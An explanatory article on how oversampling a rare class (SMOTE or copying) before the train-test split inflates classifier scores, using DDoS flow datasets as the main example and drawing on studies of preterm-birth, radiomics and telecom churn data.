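# Oversampling before the train-test split: inflated accuracy in DDoS detection, and whether AI safety classifiers share the flaw

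## DDoS traffic data, rare classes and test scores

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack is an attempt to make an online service unusable by flooding it with traffic from many machines. Recent attacks have exceeded 30 terabits per second, ten times the volume of two years earlier, according to *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can sort traffic by hand at that rate, so researchers train machine-learning classifiers on recorded traffic. These classifiers use a numerical summary of each exchange between machines to label it as attack or benign.

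Many published detectors have near-perfect scores. For one public dataset, Wu and colleagues list accuracies of 99.99% for a convolutional neural network, 99.92% for a random forest and 99.19% for a recurrent network. Campos (2026) collects many more such scores in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, including a reported 100% for a decision tree on its test data. He also notes that real intrusions remain frequent and that defenders often notice them only after weeks or months.

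Scores that high can result from doing two routine steps in the wrong order, when researchers create extra examples of the rare class before they set the test data aside. Developers of classifiers that screen AI systems' prompts and answers for harmful content can also have too few examples of what they want to catch, so their scores might have the same flaw.

### From packets to labelled flows

Data crosses a network in packets. Software first groups these into flows, each a network conversation summarised as a row of numbers. A typical detector then judges the flows, because there are too many packets to judge one by one and much of the evidence of an attack is in the pattern across packets. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) gives the standard rule that packets belong to the same flow if, within a certain time window,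 they share the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and transport protocol.

Much DDoS research uses data produced by CICFlowMeter, an open-source tool from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick. The institute's documentation for *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* explains how the tool works. The first packet of a flow determines which direction is forward. The tool then computes more than 80 statistics, many of them separately for each direction, including the flow's duration, the number and size of its packets, and the time between them. A flow under TCP, a protocol that opens and closes connections explicitly, normally ends when the connection closes. UDP has no closing signal, so a UDP flow ends at a timeout that the user sets, for instance 600 seconds. Pekár and colleagues describe how timeouts can split one long conversation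 into several rows. Rows in a traffic dataset are therefore not independent, although textbook statistics assumes they are.

Each row also needs a label, and real traffic comes without one. The makers of public datasets therefore stage the attacks themselves, so they know which machines attacked which targets and when. The schedule of the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* lists a DDoS attack by three Windows machines on one web server between 15:56 and 16:16 on Friday 7 July 2017. A flow that matches those machines and times gets the label DDoS. The benign rows come from software that imitates the browsing, email and file transfers of 25 users.

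From here on, researchers build a DDoS detector like any other classifier. They drop some columns, split the rows, train a model on one part and test it on the other. For example, in *Classification and Explanation of Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Attack Detection*, Wei, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues (2023) started with 88 columns and removed ten, including the addresses, ports and timestamp.

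### Four public datasets

Four datasets recur in this literature. The oldest is UNSW-NB15, from 2015, which UNSW Canberra built in its cyber range laboratory. It covers nine types of attack, with denial of service among them but no separate category for the distributed kind, and it comes with a ready-made division into 175,341 training rows and 82,332 test rows. CIC-IDS2017 holds five days of traffic with many sorts of attack, from password guessing to botnets. Its DDoS flows number 128,027, by the count in *DoS and DDoS Mitigation Using Variational Autoencoders* (2021), or about 4.5% of the whole. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 repeats the idea on a larger scale in Amazon's cloud, with 50 attacking machines against an imitation company of 420 computers and 30 servers. CIC-DDoS2019 holds two days of DDoS attacks of different kinds plus some benign traffic, and Wu and colleagues describe it as the most recent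 public dataset devoted to DDoS alone. (The datasets have known defects too, such as mislabelled flows.)

The table's class counts for UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 come from *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2020). The counts for CIC-IDS2017 come from *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025), and those for CIC-DDoS2019 come from Wei and colleagues, with both days added together.

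| Dataset | Flows | Benign | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 2,540,044 | 87.35% | 12.65% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | about 2.83 million | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 16,232,943 | 83.07% | 16.93% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | about 70.4 million | 0.16% | 99.84% |

In the last row, benign traffic is the rare class. A DDoS attack works by sheer quantity, so a recording made during one fills up with attack flows. In a SYN flood, for example, the attacker keeps sending SYN packets, the requests that open a TCP connection, until the server runs out of resources, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *DDoS evaluation dataset (CIC-DDoS2019)*. In *XAI-SDN*, Ahmad, Akarma and colleagues (2026) tested their detector on 1,068,487 attack flows and 9,311 benign ones from the SYN-flood part of that dataset, so only 0.86% of the flows were benign.

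The minority class, meaning the class with fewer rows, is attack traffic in three of these datasets and benign traffic in the fourth, CIC-DDoS2019. Balancing CIC-DDoS2019 with synthetic rows therefore adds artificial benign traffic and leaves the attacks as recorded. The minority class can also change within a dataset. CIC-IDS2017 is four-fifths benign overall, but attack flows outnumber benign ones in the segment that contains the DDoS run, as *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment* (2026) shows.

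### What the scores measure

Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 flows, 9,900 of them attacks and 100 benign, which is close to the mix in the SYN-flood data. The table below shows invented results as a confusion matrix, with the true classes in the rows and the model's predictions in the columns.

| | Labelled attack | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack flows (9,900) | 9,880 | 20 |
| Benign flows (100) | 40 | 60 |

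The detector misses 20 attacks and raises 40 false alarms. The next table compares its usual scores, calculated from these counts, with those of a baseline that labels every flow an attack.

| Score | Calculation | Detector | Always "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct labels ÷ all flows = 9,940 ÷ 10,000 | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Precision for attacks | real attacks ÷ flows labelled attack = 9,880 ÷ 9,920 | 99.6% | 99.0% |
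| Recall for attacks | attacks found ÷ all attacks = 9,880 ÷ 9,900 | 99.8% | 100% |
| F1 for attacks | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Recall for benign flows | 60 ÷ 100 | 60.0% | 0% |
| F1 for benign flows | same formula, with benign as the class sought | 66.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the two recalls | 79.9% | 50.0% |

The detector and the do-nothing rule have nearly the same accuracy. The rule gets 99% because 99% of the flows are attacks. The table shows that reporting precision, recall and F1 instead, as is usually advised, helps only if they are computed for the rare class, here benign traffic. In intrusion detection they are customarily computed for attacks, which gives the do-nothing rule an F1 of 99.5%. The rule does poorly on balanced accuracy and on macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of the classes. Its macro F1 is 49.7%,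 compared with 83.2% for the detector.

Most classifiers output a score for each flow, and the user picks the threshold above which a flow counts as an attack. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also raises the false positive rate, the share of benign flows wrongly flagged as attacks (40 out of 100 here). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and ROC AUC is the area under that curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a model that gives every flow the same score gets 0.5. A confusion matrix is computed at one threshold, so it gives only one point on the curve.

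This problem with accuracy appears in real studies. In a smaller comparison with 3,000 test flows, Ahmad and colleagues report that a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, reached 98.6% accuracy with a macro F1 of 77.6%. If those flows kept the dataset's 0.86% benign share, labelling everything an attack would have scored higher, at about 99.1%. The mammography data that motivated the best-known oversampling method had the same problem. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) recount in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* that a trained decision tree was right about 97% of the time, while giving every case the majority label scored 97.68%.

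Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that belong to the class being detected. If only 1% of a network's flows were attacks, and the invented detector's recall and false positive rate were unchanged, then out of 10,000 flows it would flag nearly all of the 100 attacks and also 3,960 of the 9,900 benign flows. Its precision would fall from 99.6% to about 2.5%. Real networks are likely to be closer to this case than the public data is, since *What Does Normal Even Mean?* notes that intrusion datasets contain a higher proportion of attacks than real traffic because they are meant for training.

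### Training, validation and test data

A model can do well on the rows it learned from by memorising them, so researchers split the dataset before training. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use a smaller validation set to make choices during development, such as how deep a decision tree may grow. They use the test set only once, at the end, to estimate how well the finished model will do on new traffic. Pekár and colleagues give 60/20/20 and 70/15/15 as common proportions. Many studies skip the validation set and report a 70/30 or 80/20 split.

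The simplest split is random. A stratified random split also keeps each class's share the same in every part, which matters when a class is so rare that chance could leave almost none of it in the test set. A temporal split trains on earlier traffic and tests on later traffic, which matches how a detector would be used. The choice of split can change a score substantially. Ahmad and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.05% on a temporal split and an average of 5.8% over ten stratified random splits. They attribute the gap to the benign flows, which are few and, in the temporal split, close together in time and easy to tell apart from the attacks. They consider the higher figure more realistic.

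Cross-validation splits the data repeatedly so that each part serves once as the test set. In the ten-fold version, which Campos describes as common practice in the field, the researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains ten models on nine parts each, tests each model on the part left out of its training, and averages the ten scores. Every row is used for both training and testing, and the spread of the scores gives some idea of how much they depend on chance.

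A test score is reliable only if the test rows are new to the model. Data leakage occurs when a model gets information in training that it would not have in use, which makes its test score too high. The information can come from a column. If the table includes the addresses of the three attacking machines in the CIC-IDS2017 run, a model can score perfectly by learning those addresses, without learning to recognise floods. Leakage can also happen while the data is being prepared. Many models need every column rescaled to run from 0 to 1, using the column's minimum and maximum. Computing these over the whole dataset lets the test rows affect the training rows, if only slightly. Pekár and colleagues therefore allow only cleaning by fixed rules before the split, such as deleting flows with impossible durations, and leave any step that calculates values from the data until afterwards.

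Related rows can also leak information between the training and test sets. A single attack produces thousands of nearly identical flows, and Campos warns that a random split puts some of them in each set.

### Remedies for a rare class

A class that makes up 0.86% of the rows contributes little to a classifier's total number of errors, so a classifier trained to minimise that total may perform poorly on that class. Researchers have several ways to correct this.

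Undersampling removes rows from the majority class until the classes are closer in size. *A Flow is a Stream of Packets* (2024), for example, drew about 80,000 benign and 80,000 attack flows from each dataset and then split them in half, so its test set was also balanced and no longer had the original recording's mix of traffic. Oversampling adds rows to the minority class. The simplest method repeats existing rows. SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (2002), creates new ones, each at a random point on the line between a minority row and one of its nearest minority neighbours. Intharah and colleagues count more than 34,000 works that cite SMOTE.

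Class weighting makes errors on the minority class count more in training, without adding rows. Ahmad and colleagues used it, and with their class shares an error on a benign flow would count about 115 times as much as an error on an attack. Moving the decision threshold changes only the cut-off between attack and benign, not the training or the model's scores.

Whether the split comes before or after the remedy matters most for remedies that add rows. A copied row duplicates a real row and a SMOTE row blends two real rows, so either kind, if added before the split, carries information about rows that may end up in the test set.

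## What goes wrong when rows are oversampled before the split

Resampling a whole dataset before splitting it is a common enough mistake to have its own entry in *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, a page in the manual for imbalanced-learn, a Python package that offers SMOTE. According to the entry, the mistake leads to over-optimistic scores. The cause is the way SMOTE builds its rows.

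### How SMOTE makes a flow

For a minority row x_i and a neighbour x_j, normally picked at random from the five nearest minority rows, SMOTE computes the new row as follows:

x_new = x_i + λ (x_j − x_i), where λ is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

Intharah and colleagues call x_i the seed and x_j the partner. Both are parents of the new row. The calculation below uses two invented attack flows with three columns each, and λ = 0.3.

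| | Duration (s) | Packets | Mean packet size (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed x_i | 2.0 | 40 | 60 |
| Partner x_j | 3.0 | 60 | 80 |
| Synthetic flow | 2.3 | 46 | 66 |

The duration, for instance, is 2.0 + 0.3 × (3.0 − 2.0) = 2.3 seconds. The new row gets the label "attack" because both original rows have it. The rule can produce a flow that could not exist. With λ = 0.37, for example, the new row would have 47.4 packets, but a real flow has a whole number of packets.

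### One dataset in two orders

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 benign flows and 1,000 attack flows. Balancing it requires 9,000 synthetic attack flows, for a total of 20,000 rows. The first row of the table below gives the approximate counts after a random 80/20 split of the balanced data. The second row gives the counts if the researcher splits the real data first and oversamples only the training part.

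| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Oversample, then split | 8,000 benign, 800 real attacks, 7,200 synthetic attacks | 2,000 benign, 200 real attacks, 1,800 synthetic attacks |
| Split, then oversample | 8,000 benign, 800 real attacks, 7,200 synthetic attacks | 2,000 benign, 200 real attacks |

Both training sets have the same number of rows, but when oversampling comes before the split, some of the synthetic training rows are made from rows in the test set. The test set also contains 1,800 synthetic attacks, nearly all of them blended from at least one training row. Half of the test rows are attacks, compared with one in eleven in the original data. These three faults affect different scores.

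### Training rows made from test flows

If a share t of the rows goes to the test set, a parent row lands in the training set with probability 1 − t, and both parents of a synthetic row land there with probability (1 − t)². A synthetic training row therefore has at least one parent in the test set with probability 1 − (1 − t)². At t = 0.2 this is 36%, or about 2,590 of the 7,200 synthetic training rows. About 290 of those have both parents in the test set.

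Roy (2026) checked this on real data in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*. He applied SMOTE to an entire public table of 7,043 telephone customers, 1,869 of whom had cancelled their contracts ("churned"), and then made an 80/20 split. Of the synthetic training rows, 36.6% (±2.5 points) had a parent in the test set.

The formula assumes that the two parents are assigned to the training or test set independently. With a thousand attack rows and a random split, this is very nearly true. The assumption fails if the split keeps similar rows together, for example by time or by attack run, because SMOTE's parents are neighbours and often come from the same run. If both parents were always in the same set, the share would be 20% instead of 36%.

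The 36% also understates how many of the real attacks in the test set are affected. With 9,000 synthetic rows and 1,000 real attacks, each real attack is the seed of nine synthetic rows and, on average, the partner in nine more. About 14 of those 18 rows end up in training. The chance that all nine rows seeded by a given test attack land in the test set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, so practically all of the 200 real attacks in the test set have contributed to the training data.

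### Test rows made from training flows

A synthetic test row has at least one parent in training unless both parents are in the test set. Both are in the test set with probability t², so the probability of at least one training parent is 1 − t², or 96% at t = 0.2. That is about 1,730 of the 1,800 synthetic test attacks, and about 1,150 of them have both parents in training.

| Test share t | Synthetic training rows with a test parent | Synthetic test rows with a training parent |
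|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one part in ten-fold cross-validation) | 19% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 91% |

A smaller test set thus means fewer contaminated training rows but an even less independent set of synthetic test rows.

The synthetic test rows are also easier to detect than real attacks. SMOTE only interpolates, so it never produces an attack more extreme than the ones it started from. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) also prove in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that SMOTE places very few rows near the outer edge of the minority class. Detectors are most likely to miss unusual attacks, and the synthetic rows, which make up 90% of the attacks in this test set, are unlikely to be unusual. If a detector catches 70% of the 200 real attacks and 99% of the 1,800 synthetic ones, its reported recall is (140 + 1,782) ÷ 2,000, or 96%.

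### How much a synthetic row reveals about its parents

A synthetic row can leak information about its parent flows even though it blends two of them rather than copying one. With λ uniform, it lies on average a quarter of the way across the gap between its parents, measured from the nearer one, so the narrower the gap, the closer the row is to a copy. In a flood, many flows are nearly identical. If the two parents have exactly the same values, the formula returns those values whatever λ is, and SMOTE produces an exact copy.

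Sakho and colleagues show that, with the usual five neighbours, SMOTE's synthetic rows get closer and closer to the original minority rows as the number of minority rows grows. The typical distance between a synthetic row and its seed is of the order (K/n)^(1/d), where K is the number of neighbours, n the number of minority rows and d the number of columns. With two columns, going from 1,000 to 10,000 minority rows cuts this distance to about a third. With ten columns it falls by only a fifth, and with 80 columns it hardly changes. Flow tables have about 80 columns, but many are nearly redundant (total bytes is the packet count times the mean packet size), so the data probably behaves as if it had far fewer.

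A group of synthetic rows can reveal much more than any one of them. Ganev, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *SMOTE and Mirrors*, studied SMOTE as a privacy risk and asked whether someone who sees only the synthetic rows can recover the real ones. Their method uses the geometry of the rule:

1. Look for three or more synthetic rows on one straight line. Such a line must run between two real rows.
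2. Work out where the lines cross.
3. Keep every point where at least three lines meet. That point is a real row, because every line that SMOTE draws from a parent passes through it.

On eight standard datasets, every row the method returned was real (a precision of 1.00), and it found 85% of the real minority rows on average. The share rises with the imbalance, because balancing a rarer class takes more synthetic rows per line. In the four datasets with more than 20 majority rows per minority row, the method recovered every minority row. At a ratio of 9.7, close to the 10 in the worked example, it recovered 62%.

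The proof behind the method requires continuous columns and no three real rows on one line. Flow data partly violates both conditions because it contains whole-number counts and repeated flows. More importantly, an ordinary classifier doesn't compute intersections. The result shows that the exact values of a real row can be recovered from the synthetic data, which is an upper limit on what a model could exploit.

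In a test closer to ordinary training, Ganev and colleagues trained neural networks with and without a particular row and checked whether the networks' confidence on that row revealed whether it had been in the training data. The AUC averaged 0.58 with real data alone and 0.68 with SMOTE rows added. On the dataset with the 9.7 imbalance ratio, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.58. So at moderate imbalance, a model may learn much less than the geometry would allow. How much it learns depends heavily on the kind of model.

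### Why nearest-neighbour models and deep trees profit most

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a test row the label of the closest training row. In the worked example, a real attack flow in the test set is a parent of around 14 synthetic training rows, each at a random position on a line that ends at that flow. The closest of 14 random positions is, on average, a fifteenth of the way along its line from the flow. The classifier therefore finds a row labelled "attack" very close to the test flow and would label the flow correctly even if attacks and benign traffic looked exactly alike.

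A deep decision tree can also label a test flow from the synthetic rows around it. It keeps dividing the data with cut-offs on single columns ("more than 45 packets?") until each compartment holds training rows of one class. Synthetic rows clustered around a test flow end up in their own compartment, and the test flow often falls inside it. Logistic regression is much less able to do this because it fits one weight per column, which gives it a single flat boundary through the whole dataset that cannot bend around a few rows.

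Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed that a classifier can score highly through memory alone. They generated 10,000 points with five random columns and labelled a random 10% of the points positive, so the columns could not predict the labels. When they applied SMOTE before the split, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.95. The AUC was 0.48 with SMOTE after the split and 0.49 without SMOTE, both about what guessing gives.

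*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compares the effect of leakage on different models across eight small datasets. Sharma added exact copies of a random fifth of the test rows to the training set and compared the result with a clean run on the same split. The AUC rose by 0.65 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.35 for a nearest-neighbour model and 2.55 for a random forest, which combines many deep trees. These gains are small partly because four of the datasets already had a clean AUC above 0.98.

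The nearest-neighbour model did not gain the most, though it might have been expected to. Sharma's version takes a vote among five neighbours, so the others can outvote a single copied row. Applying SMOTE before the split surrounds each test flow with several related rows, so the vote protects much less. Roy did not test a nearest-neighbour model on his churn data, so his results cannot check this, but logistic regression again gained the least of his ten classifiers. A small neural network, which can also bend its boundary, gained the most, just ahead of two tree models.

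### A test set with too many attacks

Suppose that none of the rows were related. The balanced test set would still give the wrong precision. In N flows with prevalence p there are pN attacks, and a detector with true positive rate TPR (the same thing as recall) flags TPR × pN of them. It also flags FPR × (1 − p)N benign flows, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged flows that are attacks, and N cancels out:

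precision = TPR × p ÷ (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

A detector with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.01 flags 1,900 attacks and 20 benign flows on the balanced test set. On the test set with the original mix, it flags 190 attacks and the same 20 benign flows. The last row of the table applies the formula to a network where one flow in a thousand is an attack.

| Prevalence of attacks | Precision | F1 for attacks | Accuracy |
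|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (balanced test set) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 97.0% |
| 1/11 (original mix) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 98.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 99.0% |

The detector is the same in every row. Precision and F1 are highest on the balanced test set, while accuracy is lowest there, because the detector classifies benign flows more accurately than attacks and the balanced set has a smaller share of benign flows. Recall, the false positive rate and ROC AUC don't depend on prevalence. A high AUC after oversampling before the split must therefore come from something other than the class mix, but the class mix may account for much of a high F1.

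*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) derived this formula from Bayes' theorem and applied it to a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records. At one false alarm per thousand, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to react to the alarms. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does.

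In CIC-DDoS2019, benign traffic is the minority class, so balancing instead lowers the prevalence of attacks, from over 99% to 50%. This slightly reduces precision for attacks but greatly increases precision for benign flows, which raises the macro F1.

Some software guards against this fault by default. According to *common pitfalls*, a tidymodels guide to resampling in R, tidymodels' resampling steps run on the training data and skip any new data given to the model for prediction, so the evaluation data keeps its natural class balance.

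### Copying, undersampling and class weighting

Plain copying before the split leaks more than SMOTE does. To balance the example by copying, each attack flow has to appear ten times. When one of the ten lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other nine is in training is 1 − t⁹, which is nearly 1 for a test share of t = 0.2. The model has then trained on the exact test row and its label. *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* (Blagus and Lusa, 2015) gives the exact formula for a finite dataset. The chance of a duplicate rises with the imbalance, because each row needs more copies.

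Blagus and Lusa also compared the remedies on data with no signal. They generated 1,000 rows of ten random columns, labelled a tenth of the rows as the minority class, and evaluated decision trees with two-fold cross-validation. The AUC should be 0.50 on such data, and all the methods scored that when only the training part was resampled. When Blagus and Lusa resampled before the split, they got these results:

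| Resampling before cross-validation | AUC |
|---|---|
| Copying minority rows | 0.80 |
| SMOTE, five new rows per minority row | 0.71 |
| SMOTE, two new rows per minority row | 0.64 |
| SMOTE, one new row per minority row | 0.59 |
| Random undersampling | 0.50 |

The score rose as SMOTE added more rows, and the effect was stronger in smaller datasets. With only 100 rows, copying raised the AUC by 0.40.

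Random undersampling before the split doesn't change the AUC, because it creates no new rows and so can't add copies or near-copies of test rows to the training set. But it does change the class mix of the test set, which in the same simulation raised the F1 score of a model that guessed at random from 0.17 to 0.50. A model that flags half of all rows at random has equal true and false positive rates, so its precision equals the prevalence, p. With recall at 0.5, its F1 is 0.17 when p is 0.1 and 0.50 when p is 0.5. *A Flow is a Stream of Packets* undersampled before its split, which created no copies, but its precision figures apply to a network where half the traffic is hostile.

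Undersampling is this harmless only if it removes rows at random. Blagus and Lusa warn about methods that choose which majority rows to keep by their position in the data, for example by keeping rows from a single cluster. The remaining rows are more uniform and easier to classify, so selecting them before the split makes the test set easier too. The same objection applies to SMOTE-ENN, a popular method that runs SMOTE and then deletes rows whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to the other class. Those rows are the hard cases, and running SMOTE-ENN on the whole dataset before the split also removes them from the test set.

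Class weighting neither adds nor removes rows. If a researcher calculates the weights from the whole dataset, the only test-set information that reaches training is the class ratio, which a stratified split makes the same in both sets. Roy tested this by repeating the wrongly ordered procedure with class weights in place of SMOTE. The F1 for churners stayed at 0.57, while applying SMOTE before the split raised it from 0.58 to 0.84, partly by balancing the test set. His wrongly ordered runs also rescaled the columns before the split, which made no visible difference. Sharma's average effect for rescaling too early was also close to zero.

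Moving the decision threshold adds no rows either, but it is safe only if the researcher picks the threshold without looking at the test labels. Sharma counts tuning a threshold on test data among the most serious forms of leakage.

### Overoptimism and overfitting

The inflated scores are a different problem from overfitting, though people often call them that. A model overfits when it follows its training rows so closely that it does worse on new ones. Copying rows can cause overfitting even when it is done correctly, after the split and only in the training set, because a decision tree trained on ten copies of one attack flow may create a leaf just for that flow and learn nothing about attacks in general. A sound test reveals overfitting because the test score is well below the training score.

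Oversampling before the split makes the test score too high because the test rows resemble the training rows more than future traffic will. This is a fault in the test, and whether the model also overfits can't be determined from the score. The gap between training and test scores is small because the test set largely repeats the training data, so it isn't the sign of generalisation that researchers commonly take it to be.

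Blagus and Lusa's simulation shows both problems. With copying done correctly, inside cross-validation, the trees correctly classified 23% of minority rows and 77% of majority rows. They had memorised noise, and their AUC of 0.50 was no better than chance. With copying done before cross-validation, trees trained on the same kind of noise appeared to classify 84% of minority rows correctly.

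## How much the error raises scores, and how often it is made

Resampling before the split can produce a high score even on random numbers, which contain no signal. Real data usually contains some signal, so measuring how much the error adds means running the same data and models both ways, with resampling before the split and after it. Intharah and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, for such comparisons in November 2026 and found eight, all of which reported inflated scores when resampling came first. Researchers may be less likely to publish a comparison that shows no difference, but in several of the cases below the gap is far too large for selective publication to explain.

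### Preterm birth: from near-perfect to near chance

The best-documented case concerns a public database of 300 recordings of the uterus's electrical activity, made with electrodes on pregnant women's abdomens. Of these pregnancies, 262 ended at term and 38 early. Predicting preterm birth is an unsolved problem in medicine, yet many papers reported almost perfect predictions from these recordings.

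Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies that used the database. By their reading, eight tested on a hand-picked subset of the recordings, two cut recordings into segments that could end up in both the training and test sets, and eleven oversampled before splitting. Only three had a sound method, and their results were modest. One raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.60 by adding a new feature.

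They then rebuilt all eleven of the oversampling studies, programming more than fifty features from the published descriptions. Where a description left something out, they chose whatever gave the best score. They ran each method with ten-fold cross-validation, oversampling before the split and again after it. The table shows the six studies that had reported an AUC for the whole set of recordings. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that creates more synthetic rows around minority rows that have many majority-class neighbours.

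| Model and oversampling method | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling first | Rebuilt, split first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost (boosted trees), SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

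Across all eleven studies, the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.62 when the data were split before oversampling, and nine of the eleven values were within 0.08 of 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. With only 38 preterm recordings, the AUC of even a single feature varies by 0.04 or 0.05 between random resamples of the data, so most of these models can't be distinguished from guessing. Even after Vandewiele and colleagues tried 19 oversampling methods and tuned their settings, the best AUC was 0.65.

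The rebuilt studies also suggest that the original researchers oversampled before splitting their data. Their papers didn't always make the order of steps clear, but Vandewiele and colleagues could get close to the published scores only by oversampling first. This is an inference, since a rebuilt method is never exactly the original, but it would be a strange coincidence if eleven methods matched their published scores only when this error was made.

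### Medical images and gene expression

The preterm birth dataset is a single, difficult case. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured the effect on fifteen radiomics datasets. Radiomics turns medical scans into tables of numbers that describe, for example, a tumour's shape and texture, and a classifier then uses them to predict a diagnosis or outcome. The datasets were small, with between 51 and 922 patients, and only mildly imbalanced, with at most four majority rows per minority row.

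Demircioğlu ran five-fold cross-validation thirty times on each dataset with seven resampling methods, resampling either before or after the split. He then compared the best model from each order. For methods that add rows, resampling before the split raised the AUC by as much as 0.34. For the two undersampling methods, the largest difference was 0.04. Resampling before the split also made predicted probabilities look more accurate than they were, lowering the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome) by up to 0.18.

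Demircioğlu also went back to published papers. In one, researchers had tried to predict which thyroid cancer patients had tumours in the lungs, as 212 of the 9,738 patients did. They resampled before training, and got an AUC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Random undersampling before the train-test split hardly affects the AUC, so Demircioğlu attributes most of the 0.14 gap to inflation. This was not a controlled experiment, though, and the two methods could also differ in how well they work.

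(Demircioğlu cites the preterm-birth work as having found a bias of only 3 to 10%. That is a misreading. The range is what correctly applied oversampling added to the AUC, and the wrong order added around 35 to 50 points.)

Blagus and Lusa had earlier compared the two orders on sixteen real classification tasks, ten from a public machine-learning repository and six from studies of gene activity in breast tumours. They used decision trees and 500 runs of five-fold cross-validation. The largest gap they describe was in predicting whether a tumour would return, where the AUC was 0.91 with SMOTE applied before cross-validation and 0.54 with SMOTE applied inside it. The gap was negligible on some of the other tasks.

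They also point out that the error can lead researchers to choose the wrong remedy for class imbalance. On a dataset of hepatitis patients, copying minority rows looked like the best of the methods they tried under the faulty procedure, but it was the worst under the correct one, and undersampling was much better. On most tasks, the methods performed about the same under the correct procedure. If a paper makes this error and finds that oversampling beats undersampling, the difference may come only from the leak.

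### The Telco churn audit

Roy's audit of the telephone-customer data isolates the cause better than the medical studies do, because he varied the order of the steps and the remedy for class imbalance separately. He trained ten classifiers: logistic regression, a single decision tree, seven methods that combine many trees, and a small neural network. He ran each with fifteen random seeds, each giving a different 80/20 split. He tested four versions of the data preparation, each once with SMOTE and once with class weighting, for a total of 1,200 trained models. He left every model at its default settings so that tuning wouldn't affect the comparison.

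The table shows the averages for the two versions that matter most here. F1 is for the customers who left.

| Order of steps | Remedy | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split first | SMOTE | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| Split first | Class weighting | 76.6% | 57.0% |
| Split last | SMOTE | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Split last | Class weighting | 76.7% | 57.2% |

Roy's table shows that applying SMOTE before the split raised F1 by 26.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for each of the ten classifiers. His headline figure understates the effect of SMOTE at 13.1 points because it also averages in the class-weighting runs, where F1 rose by 0.1 points.

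Leakage accounts for only part of the 26 points. Splitting last also produces a test set in which half the customers have left, compared with 27% in the real data, and F1 rises with prevalence. Roy's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. An accuracy of 76.8% and an F1 of 57.9% correspond to a recall of about 60% and a false positive rate of about 17%. On a balanced test set, the same model would have a precision of 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.17), or 78%, and so an F1 of about 68%. The next table repeats this calculation for two of the classifiers. Their middle figures are less exact because Roy gives each classifier's accuracy only as an average over both remedies.

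| | F1, split first | Same model, balanced test set | F1, SMOTE before the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten classifiers | 58% | about 68% | 84% |
| Logistic regression | 63% | about 77% | 78% |
| Decision tree | 52% | about 63% | 81% |

About 10 of the 26 points come from the changed class mix and about 16 from related rows on both sides of the split. For logistic regression, nearly all of the rise comes from the class mix, as expected from its flat boundary. For the decision tree, about 18 of the 29 points remain after accounting for the class mix.

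The class mix distorts accuracy in the opposite direction, reducing the apparent rise from the leak by almost half. The average model would have scored about 71% on a balanced test set, not 77%, so the leak raised accuracy by about 13 points. The AUC, which the class mix doesn't affect, rose by an average of 5.4 points across the two remedies. If class weighting again contributed nothing, the rise for SMOTE alone would be about 11 points.

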